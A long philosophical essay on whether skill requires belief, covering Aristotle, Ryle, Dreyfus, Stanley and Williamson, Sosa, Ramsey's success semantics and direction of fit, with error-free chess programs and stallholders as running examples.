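Aristotle argues in the *Physics* that natural things have purposes although nothing in nature plans them. Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without deliberating, and plants grow leaves that shade their fruit. He answers anyone who denies that there can be purpose without deliberation by saying, "Art does not deliberate" (translation from the Logic Museum). "Art" here translates *technē*, which covers crafts such as building and medicine. He adds that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce ships by nature.

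Builders and doctors do deliberate, so Aristotle's remark that craft does not deliberate needs interpreting. Aquinas held that a craftsman deliberates only where he falls short of the certainty of his art. A scribe doesn't deliberate about how to form letters, and a lyre player who deliberated before touching each string would seem very unskilled. Johansen, in *From Craft to Nature*, leaves more room for skilled people to deliberate. A baker doesn't normally deliberate about how to make bread, because the craft lays down the method, but she may deliberate about how much longer to let the dough rise on a cold day. Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on Nature, Deliberation, and Purposiveness*, follows David Sedley in distinguishing the craft from the people who practise it. On this reading, medicine doesn't deliberate even if doctors do, and medicine explains the purposiveness of their treatment.

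Sarah Broadie worried that Aristotle's comparison with nature removes so much psychology from craft that nothing recognisable is left. *Unseating the Craftsman* (2023) disputes that conclusion. Her worry seems overstated, because Aquinas's scribe can form an A without deliberating but presumably still has to know what an A looks like. Aristotle calls craft "productive understanding", which Coope discusses in *Aristotle on Productive Understanding and Completeness*. Although he thought craft could do without deliberation, in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he defines it as a productive state that involves *true* reasoning, and lack of craft as one that involves false reasoning.

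Aristotle also mentions mistakes in craft, such as a doctor who pours out the wrong dose. Aquinas comments that if an art had no definite end, no way of practising it would be a mistake, so mistakes are a sign that it has one. But the end does not depend on mistakes, since a doctor who never poured out a wrong dose would still be aiming at health.

### Ryle's clock and seal

Gilbert Ryle thought that philosophers had confused knowing how to do something with knowing that something is the case. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacks the idea that people act intelligently by first considering truths about what to do and then putting them into practice. His argument is a regress:

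1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering, intelligently, a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do.
3. So considering it intelligently requires first considering another proposition, and so on without end.
4. So nobody could ever do anything intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so line 1 must be false. In a 1946 lecture, Ryle adds that a clever chess player might teach a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player might memorise them all and still play stupidly, because playing well also requires knowing when and how to apply them.

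The regress shows that intelligent action can't always begin with considering something, but a skilled person could still have beliefs about what she is doing, since she can know things without considering them. The example of the stupid player shows that knowing general truths isn't enough for skill, though that knowledge could still be part of it.

Ryle also denies that good results are enough for intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but nobody calls them intelligent for that, because they meet a standard without applying it. A skilled person is "ready to detect and correct lapses", to learn from other people's examples and to improve on her own successes. Ryle's example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who is careful about every step and prepared for emergencies even if he never slips.

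A perfect performer can keep this readiness, because being ready to correct a lapse doesn't require having one. A pianist who has never played a wrong note in public may still be listening for one. In some skills, the performer also succeeds by making small corrections. A tightrope walker constantly shifts her weight to correct her sway, even when she makes no mistakes by the standard of getting across.

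Ryle must have meant more than correction. Some clocks receive a radio signal every night and reset themselves if they are slow, yet they seem no more intelligent than ordinary clocks. Their makers decided in advance what the clocks would check and how they would respond. The same is true of a chess program that checks its table against the game and recomputes a faulty entry. Suppose tournament organisers announced that stalemate would now count as a win for the player who forces it. A good human player would adjust her endgames that afternoon, but the program would keep avoiding stalemate in positions it could otherwise win. Perfect play under the old rules doesn't reveal this difference. A performer with nothing left to improve at one task can still have the readiness Ryle describes, but evidence of it has to come from other tasks.

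### Dreyfus's expert

Hubert Dreyfus thought a person could notice a lapse without believing that something had gone wrong. He and his brother Stuart thought that people begin learning a skill by following rules and gradually stop needing them. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number, while an expert changes gear when it feels right and may be unable to state any rule.

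Dreyfus took his account of that feeling from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Someone standing too close to a large painting feels a tension and steps back to relieve it, without first working out the best distance. A tennis player moves in a similar way during a rally. On Dreyfus's account, such people feel when they depart from the best "grip" on their situation and respond to that feeling, and they don't need to represent the goal they are moving towards. They can sense that things are getting better or worse without knowing what would count as complete success.

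A player who never departs from the best grip has no tension to respond to. Dreyfus answers this by comparing the feeling of tension to a radio beacon that warns a pilot only when the plane strays off course. The beacon is silent while the plane is on course, but it is still guiding the plane. It differs from a broken beacon, which is also silent, because it would warn the pilot if the plane strayed. Ryle required the same kind of readiness.

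In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe a chess demonstration. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played a slightly weaker, master-level player at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at a rate of about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games, and the brothers concluded that he could play well with no attention left for analysing the position.

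This is weak evidence. The demonstration involved one player, who was already stronger than his opponent, and the brothers don't compare these games with games Kaplan played without the adding. Robbins and colleagues got a different result in a more careful experiment, reported in *Working Memory in Chess* (1996), in which players chose moves while doing a second task. Repeating a word aloud made little difference, but tasks that occupied spatial memory or general attention made both strong and weak players choose worse moves. But those players had more time than Kaplan, so perhaps they were relying on analysis that he had no time for anyway.

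Even a better demonstration would show only that experts can play without deliberating, while Dreyfus needs to show that they play without representing anything. A chess program with an endgame table never deliberates, but it looks up a stored entry before every move. The demonstration doesn't rule out that Kaplan's brain was doing something similar.

The idea of felt tension also raises a difficulty. In thick cloud, a pilot whose plane slowly starts to bank may feel that she is flying level. Pilots learn to trust the instruments over this feeling. We would naturally call the feeling false, which implies that it represents the plane as level. Dreyfus could say that the feeling is merely a bad guide, because acting on it makes her fly worse. That would be enough for judging her skill, but when she looks at the instruments, she takes them to *contradict* the feeling. Two things can contradict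 each other only if both represent the plane as being some way. Dreyfus's best reply is probably that the pilot turns the feeling into a judgment when she reflects on it, and that only the judgment is false.

### Minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that basic minds, such as those of animals and of people absorbed in simple tasks, are directed at things without having any content. A frog is directed at flies because catching flies helped its ancestors to survive. It doesn't follow, they argue, that any state of the frog represents the world as being a certain way. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings aren't true or false. They think selection can explain what an animal responds to, but not how its mental states could come to have content. In their view, content arises only with language and other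 shared practices.

Their claim rules out desires in basic minds as well as beliefs. Replying to critics, Hutto explains that he and Myin count anything with conditions of satisfaction as content, and desires have those just as beliefs have truth conditions. On their view, the frog just responds to flies in ways that usually get it fed.

Piccinini is unconvinced in *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a post that began the exchange with Hutto. Hutto and Myin point to robots that Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s, which navigated without a central model of their surroundings. Piccinini is willing to grant that these robots manage without representations, but he doesn't think this tells us much about more sophisticated abilities. Some animals store food in thousands of places and find it again, and he says that the only explanations scientists have of this involve representations. He also argues that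 if Hutto and Myin's objections rule out every scientific theory of content, then language can't have content either, yet they insist that it does.

Hutto replies that the robots were meant to show only that thinking without content is possible. He leaves it to future research to determine how much of the mind works this way, but he is betting that representations will turn out to play a much smaller part than most scientists expect.

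Some skills seem more likely than others to work without mental representations. While someone is balancing on a bicycle, its lean affects her the whole time, so she may not need anything in her head that stands for it. A bird that hid a seed in October and digs for it in January can't be responding to the seed in the same way. If another bird has taken the seed, the first one will still dig in that spot, and something must explain why it digs there rather than anywhere else. A memory that the seed is there, now false, is a very good explanation. If no other bird ever took its seeds, the same kind of memory would presumably explain its perfect record.

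### Knowing how as knowing a truth

Unlike Ryle, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They start with grammar. Someone who knows where to find a taxi knows, of some place, that she can find one there. Someone who knows whom to call knows, of some person, that he is the one to call. By the same pattern, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

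Stanley and Williamson answer Ryle's regress by denying that people have to consider a truth before they can use their knowledge of it. In Carl Ginet's example, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without thinking about it, but she still uses her knowledge that this will open the door. This is a good answer, and it works against Dreyfus too, since someone absorbed in an activity can still know a great deal about it.

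But the definition seems too weak. Suppose Hannah, who can't ride a bicycle, watches a cyclist go by, and her friend truthfully tells her, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." Hannah now knows, of a way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, but she still doesn't know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson reply that she has to think of this way of riding in a practical manner, and not just as the way that cyclist is riding. Critics have objected that this restates Ryle's view in different terms. If thinking of something in a practical manner just means being able to do it, then the ability makes Hannah a cyclist, and the truth she knows contributes very little.

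Stanley and Williamson can point out that other kinds of knowledge also depend on how a person thinks of something. A man who sees in a mirror that someone's trousers are on fire may not realise they are his own. Once he does, he behaves very differently, but what he has learned is still a truth. So the idea of a practical way of thinking about a truth isn't absurd. But they need to explain this way of thinking without mentioning ability, and they don't really do so.

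In another of Stanley and Williamson's cases, Bob takes flying lessons in a simulator. His instructor is a malicious impostor who intends to give him bad advice and has fitted the controls with a device meant to make them respond at random. By sheer luck, the simulator responds exactly as it would have done without the device, and all the advice is correct. Bob's beliefs about flying are true and he has good reason to hold them, but their truth depends too much on luck for them to count as knowledge. Stanley and Williamson conclude that, in one good sense, he doesn't know how to fly. Many people disagree, because Bob could fly an aeroplane as well as anyone. If those people are right, whether someone has a skill depends on what she can now do, not on whether she acquired true beliefs in the right way.

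In *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson change the proposal slightly. They say that being skilled at an activity is being disposed to acquire the knowledge that guides it. A skilled tennis player, for example, is disposed to know where the ball is going in time to hit it. A disposition isn't true or false, so even on this view the truth norm is not the standard for her skill, although she can't exercise the skill without knowledge, and hence true beliefs. The view fits tennis, where the player has to keep up with a moving ball, but it is harder to apply to a program that makes perfect moves because its designers stored them. Stanley and Williamson could reasonably deny that such a program is skilled at all.

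### The archer

Ernest Sosa doesn't ask whether skill contains belief. He proposes that belief is itself a kind of performance. *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?* sets out his comparison with an archer's shot, which people can assess in three ways:

- It is *accurate* if it hits the target.
- It is *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill.
- It is *apt* if it is accurate because of that skill.

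Sosa thinks beliefs aim at truth as arrows aim at targets. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a good way of forming beliefs, and apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. Sosa counts apt belief as knowledge. In one of his cases, a gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, so the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

Sosa's account doesn't require a believer to make errors. An archer who never missed would still be shooting at a target, and someone whose beliefs were always true through her competence would be the best possible performer. But the account assumes that the process is aiming at truth. A chess program may also produce accurate, adroit and apt moves, and nothing in the account makes those moves beliefs.

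Sosa has more trouble with Laurence BonJour's imagined character Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he is one. Norman's beliefs are apt, yet they seem to lack something that ordinary perceivers' beliefs have. Sosa answers that the best performances are *fully* apt, meaning that they are also guided by a competent awareness that they would succeed through skill. A basketball player near the limit of her range may score through skill, but Sosa thinks her shot is better if she also competently sensed that it was within her range. *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?* argues that full aptness doesn't make performances better in general, so it can't explain what Norman lacks. If so, at least one standard for beliefs isn't simply a standard of skill.

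Horst's more basic objection is that skilled people can ignore the standards of their skill and remain just as skilled. A chess player facing a bad loser may see the winning move and play another to avoid a scene. A teacher can misspell a word on purpose to test her pupils. In an example that Horst takes from Sosa, a basketball player sensibly accepts a fortune to shoot from the far end of the court, though it is a bad shot. But a person can't simply decide to believe something for money when the evidence clearly shows that it is false.

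Horst illustrates this with the 2016 American election. As the results came in, someone who had expected Hillary Clinton to win had to accept that Donald Trump had won, however much it upset her. Putting off believing it until morning to get a good night's sleep would have been irrational, whereas the chess player who puts off winning is only being tactful. Horst concludes that a skill responds to reasons only as long as its owner wants to pursue its aim. Competence in forming beliefs responds to evidence whether or not the believer wants it to. He thinks this makes it more like a virtue, since a kind person who sees that someone needs help doesn't also need a wish to be kind.

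Horst points out that people can't decide how to respond to what they find when they look into a question. They can decide whether to look into it, which might make belief seem more like chess, but someone who gives up an inquiry and later stumbles on the answer will normally believe it anyway. He allows that drink, distraction and wishful thinking can interfere, but he counts these as failures of competence, not free choices.

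A defender of Sosa could compare belief with a heartbeat instead of archery. Hearts beat well or badly, and nobody chooses whether their heart beats. Sosa does recognise "functional" beliefs, some of which are passive and involve no choice. The defender can answer Horst's objection this way, but the comparison replaces skill with proper function, which thermostats and kidneys have as well as minds.

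Another problem with Horst's test is that it separates belief from skill only in creatures that want more than one thing. The error-free chess program can't throw a game for money or out of kindness, because winning is its only goal. It therefore responds to winning moves unconditionally, as believers are supposed to respond to evidence, and the test would wrongly count its moves as beliefs.

### Replacing, including or resembling

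Someone judging a process only by what it achieves can use the standards of skill instead of the truth norm. To assess an endgame move, a commentator needs to know whether it wins, not what the player believed. When a skill involves beliefs, the same work can meet one standard and fail the other. Nineteenth-century engineers drained marshes because they thought bad air from them caused malaria. The belief was false, but the drainage worked because the mosquitoes that spread malaria breed in marshes.

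The truth norm resembles the standard of hitting a target, but it isn't a standard of skill, even of skill in forming beliefs. Of Sosa's three assessments, it matches only accuracy. A lucky guess is correct by the truth norm though it shows no skill, and a careful conclusion from misleading evidence is incorrect however much skill went into it. Skill also comes in degrees, whereas one true belief is not truer than another. And as Horst's examples show, a person can set aside the aim of a skill without losing the skill, but she can't set aside truth and go on believing in the same way.

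Imagine a guide who leads people across a moor in fog and never makes a misstep. As a guide, she is perfect, whether she has a map in her head or only responds to the feel of the ground. If a walker asks her whether the bog is to the left, her answer will be true or false, but if she has only a feel for the ground, she might not have an answer. Some philosophers think she would still have a belief about where the bog is, because her steps succeed only if it is not where she is about to tread.

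## Truth as the condition under which action succeeds

When the guide on the moor steps to the right, the step succeeds only if the bog is not there, even if she has no map in her head. In 1927 Frank Ramsey suggested that a simple belief might consist only of actions with a success condition like this. His suggestion relies on a connection between truth and success that people routinely use to explain what someone did.

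### What truth adds to an explanation

Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, gives the example of Jack, who fetched a pail of water because his belief that there was one on the hill was true. If the belief had been false, Jack would still have climbed the hill but come back with nothing. So his belief and desire explain why he climbed, and the truth of the belief explains why he got the water.

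Some philosophers, called deflationists, think truth isn't needed to explain why Jack succeeded. They say he succeeded because he believed there was water on the hill, and there was. Michael Lynch objects that this loses something. If we say Jack succeeded because his belief was true, we imply that he would also have succeeded if he had believed, truly, that there was water in a bottle to his left. Will Gamester's objection concerns luck. Suppose the bucket is empty, but a generous stranger is ready to give Jack water if he goes to it. Jack believes he can get water by going to the bucket, and he can, but his success is a coincidence. Wrenn thinks deflationists can explain these differences by saying that Jack succeeded because his state of believing had *some* true content, whatever it was.

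Now suppose Jack has always come back with water. Truth can't explain why he succeeds on some days and fails on others, because he never fails. But Gamester's example shows that his perfect record still needs explaining. He might have succeeded because the water was always where he thought it was, or because a stranger always helped him. To tell which, we have to ask what would have happened if the water had been somewhere else and no stranger had been there. Explaining his record therefore depends on failures that would have happened in other circumstances.

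### Ramsey's chicken

In *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), Ramsey notes that people can say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids eating them because of unpleasant experiences. If the caterpillars are harmless, the chicken misses a meal by avoiding them, so its actions are "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". Ramsey generalises that any actions that are useful if and only if *p* might be called a belief that *p*, and that this belief is true if *p*.

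Ramsey's formula doesn't define truth as usefulness. He thought that calling it true that Caesar was murdered is only saying, perhaps with more emphasis, that Caesar was murdered. Usefulness determines what the chicken believes, and the caterpillars determine whether that belief is true. Ramsey had a different account of beliefs that people express in words, and didn't apply the formula to them.

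J. T. Whyte applied the idea to all beliefs in "Success Semantics" (1990). On his formula, as quoted in Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), a belief's truth condition is in effect whatever guarantees that the action it would cause, together with any given desire, will satisfy that desire. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, clarify that the truth condition is what has to be the case whatever the person wants, not the result of the action, which varies with the desire. For example, someone who believes that the river is frozen may walk across it to see a friend or go skating on it, and both will work only if it is frozen. They add that the relevant actions include those the belief *would* cause, not just those it has caused.

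### Two weathers and two actions

Suppose a woman has a market stall with room for only one kind of stock, and she wants to sell all of it. Every morning she is in one of two inner states. State A makes her bring umbrellas, and state B makes her bring ice cream.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| State A: she brings umbrellas | Sells everything | Sells nothing |
| State B: she brings ice cream | Sells nothing | Sells everything |

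Whyte's formula tells us to look for the weather that guarantees success. Let T(A) be the set of weathers in which the action that A causes satisfies her desire. Then T(A) = {rain} and T(B) = {dry}, so A is true if it is raining and B is true if it is dry. (If she has several desires, T(A) contains only the weathers in which A's actions would satisfy all of them. For instance, A might also make her leave her garden unwatered, which is good for the plants only if it rains.)

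A perfect stallholder is in state A on every rainy day and in state B on every dry day, so after a hundred days she has been in the top left and bottom right cells many times and never in the other two. Those two cells still help to determine what her states are about. In a town where umbrellas sold just as well on dry days, her record would have been the same, because she never brought umbrellas on a dry day, but T(A) would be {rain, dry}. The two towns differ only in the cell for state A on a dry day, which she is never in.

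This doesn't require that she be able to make a mistake. The top right cell records that people in her town don't buy umbrellas on dry days, which would still be true if something in her brain made it impossible for her to be in state A on a dry day. On this theory, as on theories that derive content from proper function, a state that can't be false can still have a truth condition. But success semantics derives that condition from what would happen if she acted, not from the state's history.

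### Never failing because nothing could go wrong

Now suppose the stallholder moves to a square without shade, where tourists buy umbrellas to keep off the sun. Both cells in the top row now say "sells everything", so T(A) = {rain, dry}, which doesn't rule out any weather. If she brings umbrellas every day, she will never fail, but the state that makes her do it is neither right nor wrong about the weather.

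People often choose an action because it is safe in this way. Dokic and Engel discuss someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, doesn't want to risk a wet picnic, and stays at home. Staying at home succeeds whether or not it rains, so its success condition does not involve the weather. Dokic and Engel conclude that the theory applies only to full beliefs, not to degrees of confidence.

There are therefore two different ways of never failing. The first stallholder tracks the weather. She brings umbrellas when it rains and ice cream when it is dry, and she would sell nothing if she brought the wrong one. The second works in the shadeless square, where umbrellas sell in any weather. Only the first has a state that is a candidate for a belief about the weather. It is only a candidate because thermostats track the temperature too. The second may still have beliefs about other things, such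 as what tourists buy.

A third stallholder brings umbrellas out of habit, in a town where it happens to rain on every market day. Her umbrellas would not sell on a dry day, so her state has a truth condition, which is always met. By Ramsey's formula, her habit would be a true belief that it is raining. This seems too generous, because she would have brought umbrellas on a dry day as well. Her success is due to the climate, not to any sensitivity to the weather. It seems reasonable to require a believer to track whether what she believes is true, although the formula does not include this requirement. Ramsey's chicken probably meets it, because the chicken learned to avoid the caterpillars by feeling the effects of their poison.

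The chess tablebase is a harder case because a won position could not have been a draw. The program's winning move from that position would therefore succeed in every possible circumstance, so the truth condition looks empty. We can avoid this problem by letting the columns of the table stand for different positions, some won and some drawn. The program moves into positions marked "win", which secures a win if the position is won but not if it is drawn. So the mark's truth condition is that the position carrying it is won, even if no drawn position ever carries it.

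In one simple game, two players take turns removing one coin from either of two piles, and whoever takes the last coin wins. If there are seven coins in total, the first player takes the first, third, fifth and seventh, so she wins whichever piles she chooses. A program that always moves first in this seven-coin game has as perfect a record as the tablebase, but nothing in it has to be right about the piles.

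*Representational Content and the Keys to Success* discusses an objection from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that theories like Ramsey's link content too closely to success to explain it. If a belief's truth condition is by definition whatever makes the action succeed, then "the stallholder sold her umbrellas because she was right about the weather" seems to mean only that she sold them because the conditions for selling them were met. The paper argues that such theories can still explain success well, and the stallholder's case suggests how. Saying she was right about the weather means that her state matched the weather and that her sales depended on the match. Neither claim is true by definition, and the second is false in the shadeless square.

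### Other beliefs and unexpected obstacles

A true belief alone rarely guarantees success. Simon Blackburn objects that someone who is right about one fact may have any amount of "rubbish in her head" that will misdirect her actions. A stallholder who is right that it is raining will sell nothing if she has gone to the wrong town. According to Nanay, the standard reply is to compare many actions, as in solving simultaneous equations. The belief that there are cookies in the cupboard causes different actions when combined with different sets of beliefs. Its truth condition is what it contributes to the success of all these actions, given that the other beliefs are true.

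Robert Brandom's objection is more serious, because it applies even when all of someone's beliefs are true. Someone who wants cookies and correctly believes they are in the cupboard won't get them if the cupboard is locked and she has never thought about that. John Perry adds that drinking from a glass depends on gravity. If gravity were much weaker, the water might fly out into the drinker's face, but it would be strange to say that everyone who drinks has a belief about the strength of gravity.

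Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. If the cupboard is locked, that belief is false. Nanay argues that this reply fails on either reading. If it means that people need such a belief in order to act, it is wrong, because it is enough that they don't believe there is an obstacle, and they often try things they think may not work. If the belief is defined as whatever has to be added to guarantee success, the guarantee is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

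Dokic and Engel reply instead that beliefs about obstacles are mostly implicit. If someone drinks from a glass, the experience would justify her in thinking that it was not glued to the table, even if this never crosses her mind. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, objects that this provides true implicit beliefs when people succeed, whereas the theory needs false ones when they fail. The objection matters even for an error-free process, which never fails, because what its states are about depends on the cells it never visits, and some of those cells contain failures.

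González de Prado Salas also doubts that comparing actions can separate a belief's truth condition from the absence of obstacles. Suppose someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. She might use it to cook pasta or to set her thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta would spoil only the first plan, and a lot of salt in the water would spoil only the second, so comparing the plans shows that her belief isn't about the pasta or the salt. But very low air pressure would spoil both, because the water would boil at a much lower temperature. A third action might show that her belief isn't about air pressure either, but there could always be another obstacle common to all three. Since people are disposed to do only a limited number of things with any belief, there may not be enough actions to rule out every obstacle.

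This is a good objection to the claim that success determines exactly what a belief is about, especially when the claim concerns animals and machines that do very few things. The mark "win" in the tablebase might mean that the position is won, or that it is won *and the power will stay on until checkmate*. But the objection doesn't threaten the distinction between the first two stallholders. State A rules out dry weather whether it means "it is raining" or "it is raining and the market is open", whereas in the shadeless square it doesn't rule out dry weather.

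### Giving up the guarantee

Blackburn's own version of the theory drops the claim that truth guarantees success. As González de Prado Salas explains, it deals with parts of a representation, such as names, instead of whole beliefs. A part refers to a thing if, when actions based on that part succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about the thing. For example, a signal in a bird's brain might refer to an insect because, when the bird catches the insect, it usually does so partly because of where the insect is. A miss caused by a gust of wind doesn't count against the theory.

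Because Blackburn starts from successes, his version seems well suited to a process that never fails. But González de Prado Salas points out that a bird catching an insect also needs suitable air to fly in. Whether an explanation of its success should mention the air depends on who is asking, since someone studying aerodynamics would want it included. He doesn't claim that this refutes Blackburn. A defender could answer that the bird's strike varies with the insect's position but not with the air. If the bird did adjust its strike to the wind, it would be much more plausible that it represents the wind too.

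Nanay returns to Ramsey's more limited proposal and applies it only to the states that immediately guide actions, which he calls pragmatic representations. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its position, size and weight. On Nanay's version, getting these right makes her more likely to succeed, whatever else she believes, but doesn't guarantee it, because the apple could still explode when she touches it.

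Nanay argues that the states that guide movements such as throwing a ball are not beliefs. Someone wearing goggles that shift everything she sees to the left will at first miss when she throws a ball at a basket, then learn to aim correctly. When she takes the goggles off, she misses again until she relearns her old aim. During this relearning, Nanay says, her beliefs about where the basket is don't change, but the state that guides her throw does. If he is right, the success of an error-free process might show what its states represent without showing that it has any beliefs.

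Nanay's version has trouble identifying what the states represent. González de Prado Salas describes a frog that shoots its tongue at the place where it represents a fly as being. It is more likely to succeed if the fly is there, but also if the fly is in the same hemisphere, or slightly to the right of that place, since the tongue may go a little astray. If we take the represented condition to be the one that raises the probability of success most, it will include the absence of wind and falling leaves.

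A process that never errs creates a further difficulty for this version. The probability of success given an incorrect representation is normally defined as P(success and incorrect) / P(incorrect). If the representation has no chance of being incorrect, this is 0/0, which is undefined, so we cannot say that success is more likely when the representation is correct than when it is incorrect. Nanay would instead have to consider how likely the action would be to succeed if someone performed it in the wrong conditions, which again depends on the unvisited cells.

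### Unused beliefs and unknown desires

Many beliefs never lead to action. Most people who know the name of an Assyrian king will never use it. Success semantics can appeal to what they would do, for instance in a quiz. The same answer works for a tablebase entry for a position that never comes up, since the entry would guide the program's moves if the position did. But an agent's dispositions may not fix every detail of what its states mean. The program would play just as well if every distance to mate were one too high, so its success in play can't fix what the numbers mean beyond their order.

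The theory also takes desires for granted, since whether an action succeeds depends on what would satisfy the agent. Whyte tried to deal with this by starting from basic desires. He thought that such a desire is satisfied, roughly, by whatever makes it go away and makes the agent more likely to act the same way next time. Chandler objects that this leaves the satisfaction of all other desires unexplained, and Dokic and Engel deny that we can say what satisfies desires without referring to beliefs.

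Suppose the stallholder secretly wants to make a loss, perhaps to get out of a family business. Bringing umbrellas then succeeds only on dry days, so the state that makes her bring them is true if it is dry. She would have been wrong about the weather every morning and sold everything when she wanted not to. The same hundred days of sales are therefore consistent with her wanting to sell and always being right, or wanting to lose money and always being wrong.

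## Telling belief from desire when nothing goes wrong

To find out whether the stallholder wants a profit or a loss, an observer has to distinguish her beliefs from her desires. Most philosophers who try to explain the difference start with the example of a shopping trip.

### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man shopping with a list from his wife, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. If both men do their jobs, the two lists match, but they still differ in what counts as a mistake. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. But if he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective should change his list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the two lists to illustrate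 direction of fit, with beliefs like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's.

Michael Smith distinguished belief from desire by their dispositions instead of by mistakes. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote his definition from *The Moral Problem* (1994). On this definition, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that *p* is not the case, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes her to bring *p* about. For example, a woman who believes that her window is shut tends to stop believing it when she sees it open, but if she wants it shut, she tends to keep wanting that and to get up and shut it.

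Both definitions rely on a mismatch between a state and the world, and an error-free process has none. *Against representations with two directions of fit* makes the general point that a belief that there are bananas in the basket and a desire that there be bananas in the basket have the same content, so both fit the world in the same way when the bananas are there.

Two clues remain when nothing goes wrong, but neither is reliable. The shopper's list existed before he bought anything, while the detective's grew as the shopper bought things, though a weather forecaster's beliefs also come before the weather. Desires often lapse once satisfied, as wanting a cup of tea usually does after the tea, whereas the belief that one has had tea remains. But someone who wants to stay healthy doesn't stop wanting it because she is healthy.

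### Mismatches that never happen

The obvious remedy is to ask what would happen if the list and the basket didn't match. Suppose the shopper has never brought home the wrong thing and the detective has never written it down. If someone had secretly swapped the butter in the basket for margarine, the shopper would have gone back for butter, and the detective would have changed his list. This is true of them even if nobody ever touches the basket. So we can still tell belief from desire when someone has a clean record or is reliable in the right conditions.

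A mind that is infallible by nature is a harder case. *Against representations with two directions of fit* imagines one God whose beliefs are never mistaken and another whose desires are never unfulfilled. If, impossibly, the first God had a false belief, the right response would be to change the belief and not the world. This seems correct, but on the standard theory of such statements, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every claim about what would happen if something impossible were the case is true, including the claim that God would keep the belief and change the world. The paper suggests that changing the belief may be the right response by definition. If so, nobody can use the right response to find out whether a given state is a belief, because they would have to know that already to say which response is right.

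Sobel and Copp think Smith's definition fails even for ordinary people. On that definition, a perception "with the content" that *p* is not the case is supposed to drive out the belief that *p*. A person can have such a perception while suspecting an illusion. Smith needs this wording because he is trying to explain what a belief is, so he can't say that the belief lapses when the person comes to *believe* that *p* is not the case. Nor can he say that it lapses when she *perceives that* *p* is not the case, because perceiving that the road is wet involves believing that it is wet. But his wording gives the wrong result when an experienced driver sees what look like puddles ahead on a hot day. She has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

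Sobel and Copp add other counterexamples. Jim surely believes that two and two make four, and he would stay certain of it even if it appeared to be false. Sue supports whichever football team is winning, so her desire that her team do well disappears when it starts to lose. By Smith's definition, Jim's belief seems to count as a desire and Sue's desire as a belief.

Smith might require that the person take the perception as evidence against *p*. But taking something as evidence is itself a belief, so the definition is circular again. Sobel and Copp also don't think it helps to follow Anscombe and define the difference between belief and desire by what *ought* to change. A rule that beliefs should be true and desires need only be satisfied presupposes the difference between being true and being satisfied. They also think beliefs and desires are subject to different norms because they are different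 kinds of state, not the other way round.

They suggest that beliefs and desires differ in many ways at once, including the inferences they take part in. This helps us tell the two apart in people who never fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nora, who wants tea and so tends to act, feel and think in certain ways. Even if Nora always gets her tea, she first feels an urge for it and her thoughts turn to it. The chess program has no urges or wandering thoughts, so finding a desire in it requires a different test.

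One possibility is to ask whether the state depends on the facts or the facts depend on the state. Smith brought in a perception because facts affect a belief only if the believer takes them in, and people often don't. An error-free process that works by tracking the facts always takes in the relevant ones, so we can leave out the perception in its case. If the shopper had bought fish, the detective's list would have included fish. If the *shopper's* list had included fish, he would have bought fish. In both cases, the list matches the purchases. The same test works for an all-knowing and all-powerful God. If Jones had not mowed his lawn, God would not have believed that he did, and if God had willed that Jerusalem stand, it would have stood. Those situations are possible even though a false divine belief is not.

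This test has exceptions too. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail, but their state is still a belief. Sue's desire depends on the results, as a belief normally would. So the direction of dependence is good evidence of whether a state is a belief or a desire, but it does not define the difference.

The test gives a clear answer for the chess tablebase. The marks for "win", "draw" and "loss" vary across positions with the results that perfect play would produce. The rule that picks the best available mark stays the same whatever those results are, and what happens on the board depends on that rule. Someone could reverse the rule without changing any marks, and the program would then head for its own quickest defeat against an opponent playing to win. The marks are therefore more like beliefs and the rule is more like a desire, even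 if neither is rich enough to be one.

### The hen's call and the table of moves

A tablebase that stores only best moves has no separate rule to reverse, because an entry such as "rook to a8" both records the best move and makes the program play it. The table would be of little use to someone who wanted the program to lose, since it doesn't show which of the other moves is worst.

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) describes states of this kind, which Millikan named after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. Her simplest example is the call a hen gives when she finds food. The call describes, because it works properly only if there is food where she is, and it also directs, because its function is to make the chicks come and eat. If the chicks had ordinary beliefs and desires, the call would make them believe there was food over there, and they would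 combine this belief with a desire to eat and work out that they should go. Millikan thinks it is reasonable to assume that nothing like this happens and that the call leads directly to running.

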